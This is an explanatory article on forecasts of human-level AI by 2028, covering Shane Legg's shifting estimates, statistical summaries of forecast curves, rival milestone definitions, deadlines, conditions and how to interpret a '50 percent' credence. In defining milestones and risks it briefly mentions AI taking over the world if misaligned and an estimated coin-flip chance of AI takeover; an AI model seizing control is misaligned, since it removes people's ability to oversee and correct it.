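# Forecasts of human-level AI by 2028: what they mean, how to state them and how to judge them

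## The forecast of human-level AI by 2028 and the terms used to state it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though forecasters set the exact threshold differently. A timeline forecast estimates when such a system will arrive. A complete forecast is a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities across the possible dates instead of picking one. In late 2026, some prominent forecasters put the chance of AGI by about 2028 at 50 percent or more, while forecasts from several surveys and expert panels don't reach 50 percent until the 2040s or later.

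Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and its chief AGI scientist, made the best-known of the early forecasts. He has restated it in public for 17 years and has used the year 2028 in more than one way.

The date matters because people act on it. Legg said at the SXSW festival that for a long time researchers would not work on AGI safety because they thought AGI was a century off, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Legg's company was launching an institute to debate what comes after AGI, including safety and how to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously,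 according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Broad timelines* argued that most people should focus on early arrival, partly because those futures are riskier and partly because it is easier to aim work at them.

### From a date to a distribution

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of 7 December reviewing predictions, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". He added that sceptics would deny it when it happened. A year later he dated the prediction to 1999. In 2023 he recalled forming the belief around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. These dates rest on his own recollection and differ by about two years.

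In 2009 he argued that the fastest supercomputers were on course for 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, so computing power would probably no longer limit AGI. The remaining obstacle was algorithms. He thought neuroscientists already had a fair idea of how the brain learns from reward, but the cortex was much harder to understand, and he did not expect them to succeed soon. He guessed that machine-learning researchers would find a solution first, and would have models good enough to fill the cortex's role in an AGI within ten years.

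That December, Legg stated his prediction in a new form, having tried to put numbers on his beliefs more systematically. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* gives a most likely year of about 2025, an expected value of 2028, and a "90% credibility region" (a range that he thought 90 percent likely to contain the date) from 2018 to 2036. He explained that he had not become more pessimistic, and that the probability he gave to the years between 2030 and 2040 raised the expected value.

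In the first reply under the post, Carl Shulman, a regular commentator on AI forecasts, asked how Legg could be 90 percent sure of an 18-year window when people of similar ability and knowledge would probably choose quite different ones. Legg answered that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and AGI, and that the handful he had asked held roughly similar views, though he conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, as someone who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg wrote. That isn't much of an answer to the objection, because a forecaster can have a sensible central date and still be far too sure of it.

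*Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009), a blog post from the same month, reported the figures correctly in the text, but its title left out the range and gave "2025!" instead.

### Mode, median, mean and interval

Legg's three numbers summarise one curve. One way to picture the curve is as 100 counters on a calendar, each marking the date AGI arrives in one of 100 equally likely futures.

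- The mode is the year with the tallest pile of counters. It is the single most likely year, but it may hold only a handful of the 100.
- The median is the date by which 50 of the counters have appeared. The forecaster thinks it as likely as not that AGI will have arrived by then.
- The mean, or expected value, is the sum of all 100 dates divided by 100.
- The 80% interval is what remains after removing the ten earliest counters and the ten latest. It runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

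If the counters formed a symmetrical heap, the mode, median and mean would fall on the same date. Heaps of arrival dates are usually lopsided, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive any number of years from now. Most counters bunch together at the earlier dates, and the rest spread out over later ones in what statisticians call a long tail. If the ten latest of the 100 counters each moved 50 years later, the mode and median would stay the same, but the mean would move five years later, because ten times 50 years, shared among 100 counters, is five years. Legg noticed this effect when dates in the 2030s moved his mean past 2025.

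By the end of 2010 he was describing his curve as log-normal, which is a standard shape for quantities that cannot fall below zero and have a long upper tail. Here the quantity is the waiting time. In a log-normal forecast, AGI is as likely to take more than twice the median wait as it is to take less than half of it. If m is the median wait and s measures the spread, then

mode = m × e^(−s²) and mean = m × e^(s²/2).

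Legg's mode is 15 years from the start of 2010, and his mean is 18 years. The mean divided by the mode is 1.2, which equals e^(3s²/2), so s is about 0.35 and the median wait, m, is about 17 years. This reconstruction puts his median at 2027.

On the same curve, the chance of AGI is about 36 percent by the mode and about 57 percent by the mean, so it matters which average a reader uses. If the curve accurately reflects Legg's beliefs, he thought AGI would probably not exist by 2025, the mode, though a reader could have taken that year from a headline as his forecast.

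His 90 percent region is probably the narrowest span of years that holds 90 percent of the probability. On the reconstructed curve, that span runs from 2018 to about 2037, which is very close to the range he published. Trimming 5 percent from each end of the curve instead gives roughly 2020 to 2040, which is later than his range. If he did use the narrowest span, about eight points of the excluded 10 percent fall after the range and only two before it.

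The mean also can't be calculated if AGI never arrives in some of the 100 futures, because those futures have no date to include. The median can still be calculated as long as there are fewer than 50 such futures. Legg avoided the problem by making his forecast conditional on nothing crazy happening, "like a nuclear war".

### 2028 as a mean and as a median

In 2011 Legg answered an emailed questionnaire on the risks of AI. He was asked for the years by which he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. He replied 2018, 2028 and 2050, so 2028 was his median estimate.

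On the last day of the same year he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. (He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years: a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of it learned.) Here 2028 is the mean again. The two statements cannot describe the same curve. A log-normal curve happens to fit the questionnaire answers well, which makes it possible to fill in what each statement leaves out:

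| | Blog (2009 to 2011) | Questionnaire (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2025 | about 2022 (calculated) |
| Median | about 2027 (calculated) | 2028 |
| Mean | 2028 | about 2032 (calculated) |
| 80% interval | about 2021 to 2036 (calculated) | 2018 to 2050 |

The medians differ by only a year, but the upper ends differ by about 14 years, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know how long AGI might take if it is late. Legg may have had a broader range of obstacles in mind when he filled in the questionnaire, or he may not have checked one set of numbers against the other, since people asked for percentiles seldom work out the mean those percentiles imply.

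Legg's forecast is best known in its 50 percent version. In the October 2023 podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel read aloud Legg's 2011 blog forecast, including its mean and mode, and asked how he had come so close to what now looked reasonable. Legg traced his reasoning to Kurzweil. Computing power and data would both grow exponentially, which would reward anyone who found algorithms able to use them, and during the 2020s it would become possible to train models on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He then restated the forecast as a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, defining AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do. He expected somebody to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, to which he replied, "Come on, I said 50% chance." He added that he would not be surprised if AGI had not come by then.

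Reporters conflated Legg's old and new statements. A press story that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* said that Legg announced the 50–50 stance on his blog at the very end of 2011. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the same account in *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. But the blog forecast that Patel read out gave a mean and a mode, and Legg had attached 50 percent to 2028 in the questionnaire. The error is numerically small, since the blog curve puts the chance of AGI by its mean only a little above half. However, it makes the forecast look more fixed than it was and hides the disagreement over the tail.

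### From 50 to 65 percent

Legg's estimate did not change over the next three years. He stood by 50–50 at SXSW in March 2024, though ITPro Today also reported him as saying that practical deployment of AGI was "decades away", because costs would have to fall and robotics mature. A forecaster can therefore expect a capability to exist long before it is widely used.

Legg later changed the name of the event to "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He gave it a 50 percent chance by 2028 in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, released on 11 December 2025. He expected full AGI, which would also cover exceptional human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent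 chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is close to what he had called simply AGI in 2023, so the new name probably did not make the target easier. It did make clear that he was not giving even odds to a machine as capable as Einstein by 2028.

In mid-September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50 percent, and he thought it premature to declare AGI achieved, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* relayed both remarks from the Financial Times.

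Ten weeks later, in replies on X on 25 November 2026, Legg revised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028, putting it first at "over 50%" and then at "65%". Inc. Russia reported a rise from 50 to 65 percent, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described Legg as moving his nearly two-decade-old timeline forward. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and a proof-checking program could verify it line by line. A proposed quantum theory of gravity, worked out with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, followed within days, and physicists were still contesting it when VentureBeat's article appeared. These results may have influenced Legg's revision, but the timing does not establish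 that they did, or how much weight he gave to each.

The 15-point rise, from even odds to nearly two to one, may understate the change, because he may also have moved the deadline a year earlier. "Before 2028", taken literally, ends on 31 December 2027, whereas his joke about being told off in 2029 implies that his 2023 forecast ran to the end of 2028.

Legg's new figure of 65 percent also gives only one point on the curve. It means his median must be earlier than 2028, but the other 35 percent of the probability could all fall in 2029 or be spread across the rest of the century.

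## Choosing the event, the deadline and the conditions

A timeline forecast starts by defining what would count as the event. Legg gave a 65 percent chance of minimal AGI, but Inc. Russia reported it as the chance of AGI. Omitting "minimal" changes the expected date by several years on Legg's own estimates.

His colleague Hassabis sets a higher bar. He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. So two leaders of the same company give dates around 2028 for what are probably different events, and Hassabis may be the more optimistic.

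### Eleven milestones

The eleven milestones in the table come from six groups of forecasters. Legg supplied two. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses three, which progress from automated coding to automated research to expert-level work of nearly every kind. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describe these three for general readers, and *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) adds technical versions.

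The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests), defines AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers about two milestones, and later forecasters often quote the wording of those milestones.

The forecasting site Metaculus hosts two questions. The easier one originally asked about AGI, under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. It now asks about "weakly general" AI, under the title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020). Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the harder one. The last milestone comes from *Broad timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord.

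| Milestone | Source | Wording | What it adds, and which way that moves the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | The Decoder, on Legg | An agent that "can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform" | Ordinary people set the standard (earlier), but no weak point may survive months of searching (later) |
| Full AGI | The Decoder, on Legg | "The entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements" | New scientific theories, symphonies (later) |
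| Automated Coder (AC) | Kokotajlo and colleagues | A company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for the work | Coding only (earlier) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather "rely solely on automated AI researchers" than have the world's best human team without AI | AI research only (earlier), at the level of the best people (later) |
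| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Kokotajlo and colleagues | "At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | Top experts in nearly every field (later), with no need for a product on sale (earlier) |
| The panel's AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | Can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", on "at least 90%" of the useful non-physical tasks, for "no more than 5x the cost" of human labour | Every desk occupation, a cost limit and a product on sale (later) |
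| High-level machine intelligence | AI Impacts, quoted in *Broad timelines* | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Physical work, and a price below a human wage (later) |
| Full automation of labor | AI Impacts, quoted by the AI Futures Project | "All human occupations becoming fully automatable" | Every job, physical ones included (later), though nobody has to adopt the machines (earlier) |
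| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | A "single unified software system" that passes four tests | Fixed tests at the level of a typical graduate (earlier) |
| First general AI | Longterm Wiki, copying Metaculus | Passes a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test", scores 90 percent across a wide set of exam questions and can "satisfactorily assemble" a model car | Robotics (later) |
| Transformative AI | *Broad timelines* | "Powerful enough to take over the world were it misaligned", and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | A large effect on the world (later) |

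Two definitions that otherwise look alike can set different limits on cost. Suppose an AI does a lawyer's work as well as a very good lawyer, at three times the lawyer's wage. It meets the panel's cost limit of five times the wage but fails the AI Impacts test, which requires the AI to be cheaper than the lawyer. At 20 times the wage it would fail both. It might still count towards TED-AI, because the technical version of that milestone limits computing power instead of price. A TED-AI must be able to automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources. It must also be able to do any tenth of those jobs on half the country's AI computing power.

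Definitions also differ in how much failure they allow. The panel's definition lets an AGI fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. Legg would give teams of people months to look for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, so a single persistent weakness could disqualify it. Metaculus accepts a single demonstration of its harder Turing test, in which judges question a person and a machine and try to identify the machine.

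The AI Impacts pair shows how far phrasing alone can move a date. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could fill every occupation. One would expect the two milestones to arrive at about the same time. Yet the 2023 survey produced a median of 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, as the AI Futures Project notes. Most of that 69-year gap probably reflects what "task" and "occupation" bring to mind. (The AI Futures Project's own paraphrase of the first milestone also drops "more cheaply", so anyone who relies on it will think the bar lower than it was.)

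Precise criteria are easier to check, but they can fail to capture the idea they are meant to define. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that Metaculus's harder definition is too strict because it includes assembling a model car. Robotics lags behind, so a system that can already do remote jobs may not yet qualify. The article also considers the definition too lax, since it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insight.

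The easier question requires a system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns with 90 percent accuracy, reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The system must have trained on fewer than ten SAT papers. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than that, so the clause could now disqualify a system that can easily do the mathematics. Readers have disagreed about which requirement is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picked the Turing test, because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the machine fail. A bettor on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited the video game and the rule that one unified system must do everything.

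Some forecasters word the same milestone in several ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's post defines AGI by the 90th percentile of professionals in the main text, but a footnote refers to "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks and leaves out the cost limit. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI both as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as able to automate all white-collar work, which goes further than automating 95 percent of remote jobs. In one passage, Ord describes AI that could take over, or has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. In another, he joins two of these thresholds with "and". The "and" version can't arrive earlier than the "or" version and may arrive much later.

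Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog have objected that "virtually all" has no definition, and that layoffs are a terrible test because labour laws can prevent them. The technical versions address most of this. They replace "virtually all" with the 95 percent figure and define an AC by productivity, so that a company with one could remove its human coders and work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. This definition doesn't require anyone to lose a job, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the milestone has passed.

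A change in definition can also be mistaken for a change in forecast. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, which had to work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The group has since replaced this with the AC as its main coding milestone. The AC has a weaker efficiency requirement, which by itself should make the forecast date earlier.

### The deadline

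"By 2028" can mean before 2028 begins or before it ends. Suppose that in early December 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If the risk of arrival is the same in every remaining month, the chance by the end of 2027 is only about 30 percent.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz avoids the ambiguity by giving a view for each date. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but if nobody slows development down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. Someone who heard only "SAR by 2028" could not tell whether he thought it likely. The distinction is easily lost in headlines. A Tom's Guide article gave Hassabis's window as 2028 or 2029, but its headline mentioned only 2028.

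A deadline also needs a rule for when the milestone counts as reached. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, counts it as reached when someone develops a system capable of passing an adversarial Turing test against a top-5-percent human who can consult experts. Metaculus uses the date of the first public description of the system and its abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel requires a system that customers can buy.

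These moments could be months apart or more. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and attributed it to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model it had just released. If a laboratory kept AGI internal in the same way, the moment Samotsvety counts could come before the one the panel counts.

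Effects on the world can come even later. Mowshowitz lists several events that a timeline may refer to, including the development of a system, its first physical impact, the point at which humans no longer direct AI research, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### The conditions

Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Legg assumed in his early forecasts that nothing like a nuclear war would intervene. The Metaculus questions have no such condition, so a forecaster's estimate has to account for events such as a Chinese war over Taiwan, which users there list among the factors that could move the date.

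To compare the two sorts of forecast, one has to put the condition back in. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50 percent chance before 2028 if nobody slows development, thinks there is a 70 percent chance that nobody will, and gives it only a 10 percent chance if somebody does. The unconditional forecast is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

The forecaster could truthfully publish either 50 or 38 percent. Some conditions are easier to miss. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80 percent chance, so the two answers together imply roughly a 40 percent chance (half of 80) of AGI by 2050.

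A conditional forecast can't be tested if its condition isn't met. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of SAR in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and another gives 10 percent. If a slowdown happened, we could not tell which forecast was better. This could well happen to the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and if governments and companies took that advice, the condition would not be met.

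The untested cases probably wouldn't be a random sample either. Companies and governments are more likely to slow down when AI looks close to a dangerous threshold, so the forecasts that can be scored would come disproportionately from futures where progress looked less alarming.

Conditional forecasts are still useful, because anyone deciding whether to support a pause needs to know what would happen without one. But the forecaster needs to define "substantial" before the deadline. Otherwise, if the event hasn't happened by then, they can point to any delayed product as the slowdown. Publishing an unconditional forecast as well provides one that can be scored whether or not there is a slowdown.

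### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some commentators make a serious case that the word AGI is too vague to use in a forecast at all. If people can define it differently enough, the same forecast can be right under one definition and wrong under another.

The meaning of "AGI" has certainly broadened. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. To him they were "general" because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before industry took up the term, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, another of those researchers, has used GPT-6 Astra and finds that it does only what he could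 do himself, but faster.

In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that frontier AI systems already qualified as AGI, as Ord recounts in *Broad timelines*. Ord would set the bar a little higher, but he agrees that the question is debatable.

The claim reached a much wider audience in September, when OpenAI released Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" as a historical claim that people can confirm only in retrospect, not as a report that Astra had passed a test.

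Some of the evidence for Astra is strong. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, it scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. The organisers, ARC Prize, caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. That score gives little support to a claim that Astra can match professionals in every desk occupation, although it does not show what share of any job Astra could do.

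By November Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and answered "almost". The model fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and "jagged" is his word for this unevenness. Legg's search for weak points would presumably find such gaps. The model would fail Ord's test because that test requires civilisation-scale change. Much of the disagreement is about where to set the threshold, so people who agree about everything these models can do could still disagree about whether they meet it.

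Ord answers the vagueness objection by comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers who see the cloud from the valley pack ropes for the poor visibility inside it and cameras for the view above. As they climb, visibility falls gradually, so no single step takes them into the cloud, but they were still right to pack the ropes. Ord argues that the ideas of AGI and superintelligence are similarly useful for planning from a distance, but much less useful at the boundary.

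That is a good defence of using a vague idea for planning, but not for scoring a forecast. Scoring means deciding borderline cases, where a vague idea works worst. A forecaster therefore needs a more precise definition before inviting anyone to check the date.

### A question a stranger could resolve

The choice of judge matters as much as the choice of test. Metaculus can resolve its question on weakly general AI based on a confident, credible statement by developers that their system meets the criteria. Disputes go to the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one person refused to bet because he considered those experts biased.

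The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether most of its own panel will agree that AGI exists. This question will have a clear answer, but it makes the forecast partly a prediction about the panel's opinions. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has had to revise a report after a critic found an error connected with this kind of question.

Suppose, then, that a forecaster has said "AGI by 2028", means Legg's minimal AGI, and wants a stranger to be able to settle it. The question might read:

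> Will a single AI system, in a version its developer has finished by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2028, pass the test below?

The numbers in the rules are choices, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

- Test: an independent testing body draws 300 everyday cognitive tasks by lot from a sealed bank. They might include explaining a lease, keeping a small shop's accounts for a month or learning a new card game from another player. Fifty randomly chosen adults try each task. The system, working without human help, must match the median adult on at least 95 percent of them, which leaves some room for bad luck and faulty questions. Three outside teams then have three months and full access to find an everyday cognitive task that most adults can do and the system cannot. A weakness counts if the system fails eight of ten fresh versions of the task.
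- Date: testing may continue until 30 September 2029, but the version under test must be the one finished by the deadline. Its price doesn't matter, and the developer need not have put it on sale.
- Judge: the forecaster names one judge, a sceptic names another, and those two choose a third, all before the question opens. None may work for an AI developer or own shares in one. They decide by majority vote whether the testers followed the rules and whether the system passed.
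- Fallback: a reserve, named at the same time, replaces any judge who withdraws. If the judges still have no majority by 31 December 2029, the testing body's published result stands. If no developer submits a system, the answer is no.
- Conditions: none. If a war, a law or a voluntary pause prevents the system from arriving, the answer is also no.

The question could still resolve "no" even if minimal AGI exists, because a laboratory could build it and decline to submit it for testing. A forecaster who thinks such a system has a 50 percent chance of existing by the deadline, and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable to testers if it does exist, should put 45 percent on this question.

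## What "50 percent by 2028" says, and how it ages

Once a forecaster has fixed the event, the deadline and the conditions, only the probability is left to interpret, and that is harder when the event can happen only once. A casino knows that a roulette ball lands on red a little under half the time because the wheel has spun millions of times, but nobody can rerun the 2020s to see how often AGI is built by 2028.

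The 50 percent is a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 percent (certain it won't happen) to 100 percent (certain it will). Two people can hold different credences about the same event without either making a mistake, because they may have seen different evidence.

### Betting odds and track records

Betting gives a credence a definite meaning. Someone with a credence of 50 percent that minimal AGI will exist by the end of 2028 should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if it does and nothing otherwise. At 65 percent, the price is $65. The willingness to take either side matters because someone who would buy at $50 but refuse to sell at $60 either thinks the event is likelier than 50 percent or dislikes betting.

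The prices also have to be consistent. Suppose someone pays $50 for that ticket and $60 for a second one, which pays $100 if there is no minimal AGI by the end of 2028. They have spent $110 and will collect $100 whatever happens. To avoid a certain loss, their credences that minimal AGI will and won't arrive by then must add up to 100 percent. So anyone who forecasts a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 must also accept a 50 percent chance that it won't arrive by then.

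Real bets on AGI are a poorer guide to belief than these imaginary ones, because a person who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, has little use for winnings if it arrives. They may refuse to pay $50 for the ticket even though they think the event is as likely as not.

A single outcome can't show whether 50 percent was the right credence, since the forecaster thought either result equally likely. But over many forecasts, about half of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 50 percent will happen. An article in Issues in Science and Technology contrasts the weather forecasters studied by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, "who know how much they know", with the experts studied by Philip Tetlock, "whose confidence should be discounted". A listener can't tell which kind a forecaster is until the forecaster states their confidence in numbers and somebody compares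 those numbers with events.

AI researchers have made enough forecasts for a first comparison with what happened. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists AI milestones with the year each one happened, if it had, and the year by which researchers surveyed in 2022 gave it a 50 percent chance of happening. According to the article, AI could sort previously unknown objects into classes in 2021, but the researchers' 50 percent year was 2025. Some of them were apparently forecasting something that had already happened, either because they had missed it or because they interpreted the milestone more strictly.

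Such a record is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because errors about AI are correlated. Someone who underestimated language models in 2020 would probably have forecast translation, essay writing and coding too late, and those three misses would reflect one mistake. It can also help to check an individual's other forecasts. Legg's 2009 prediction came with a forecast of supercomputer speeds, which a reader logged at the time on PredictionBook, a site where people record predictions and check them later.

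### What the number does not mean

A forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2028 gives 2028 as the median, not as the predicted date. In *Broad timelines*, Ord observes that academics may hope people will take a named year as a median, but most people take it as the moment "they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened.

A 50 percent forecast means the event is as likely to happen as not, but people often treat 50 percent as a dividing line. *How Uncertainty Influences Lay People's Attitudes and Risk Perceptions* describes focus groups on genetic testing in which many participants read any risk above 50 percent as high and looked for a hopeful reading of anything below it. One man found even a risk of 50 to 60 percent easy to live with, because he could tell himself, "I'm in the other half." Someone who applied the participants' rule to Legg's forecast would read his move from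 50 to 65 percent as a change from "maybe" to "yes". But 65 percent leaves a 35 percent chance that the event won't happen, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one or a two with a die.

A third misreading is to treat the figure as a measure of progress, as if AGI were half built. A project can be nine-tenths complete and still have little chance of meeting its deadline if the last tenth is the hard part. Benchmark results add to the confusion because they also come as percentages. GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6 percent on a computer-use test measures its performance on that test, and converting the score into a probability that AGI will arrive by some date requires a separate argument.

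### When "fifty-fifty" means "I don't know"

People also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Surveys in the 1990s that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, got suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. In two studies of this "blip", Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, compared open-ended questions with a response scale that showed the possible answers. The blip disappeared when people used the scale. The researchers concluded that open-ended questions lead some people to write 50 for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they don't know.

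Interviews supported this explanation. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports that people who thought aloud while answering open-ended questions in the 1999 research commonly used the phrase to express uncertainty rather than give a number. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People who had answered 50 percent were more likely than others to say they didn't know.

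In the 2018 research, Bruine de Bruin and Carman randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to estimate risks such as catching flu by typing a number, clicking on a line from 0 to 100 percent, or clicking on a line that then magnified the area around the click. The share of answers at exactly 50 percent was 10 percentage points lower with the plain line than with typed answers, and 12 points lower with the magnifier. Much of the difference arose because the lines recorded two decimal places and a click seldom landed on 50.00. After rounding to whole numbers, the differences were 4 and 5 points. The effect was modest but consistent across the questions, and answers given on the lines matched people's health and behaviour at least as well as typed answers did.

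In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) looked for a way to redistribute the surplus of fifties. Their comparisons suggested that people who say 50 in this sense might choose any number when they see a scale, so it would be wrong to treat these fifties as estimates near the middle.

These studies asked the general public about health and the weather, so they don't show how often AI researchers do the same. People who were better with numbers gave fewer fifties in the Dutch survey. An AI survey with an open-ended question about 2028 could still collect some, and asking about more than one deadline is an easy way to look for them. A respondent who gives 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 50 percent by the end of 2040 has implied that AGI has no chance of arriving in the 12 years between, which hardly anybody believes. The respondent is probably reasoning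 that AGI will either arrive or not, so each possibility gets 50 percent whatever the deadline.

Legg's 50 percent passes this test. In 2011 he gave separate dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and he has explained his reasons many times. A rough phrase can also rest on a detailed argument. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He set out his evidence over three evenings of lectures.

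Even a well-argued 50 percent forecast of AGI could change a lot after a single new model. By contrast, a 50 percent estimate for the next toss of a coin known to be fair should not change after a hundred more tosses. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone how much new evidence could change it.

### What one number leaves out

By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had published a full probability curve for the arrival of TED-AI, his group's top-expert milestone. Ord reports in *Broad timelines* that the curve peaked in 2028, but that Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median year was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. It would have been accurate to write either that Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year or that he thought this kind of AI would probably not exist by then.

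Ord also divides the curve by American presidential terms:

| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's chance that TED-AI arrives in it |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Any later time, or never | 24% |

More than ten of the last 24 percentage points must lie beyond 2050, because the 80% interval ends after that year. The median falls in the second row, but a government that planned only for that row would have a nearly two-in-three chance of being unprepared.

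Ord imagines talking a clever policymaker through the curve. The policymaker concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside even that range. Ord concedes that this undersells the curve, which puts more than twice as much probability on the next four-year term as on the one after it. But he considers the policymaker's summary much better than "4 years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five.

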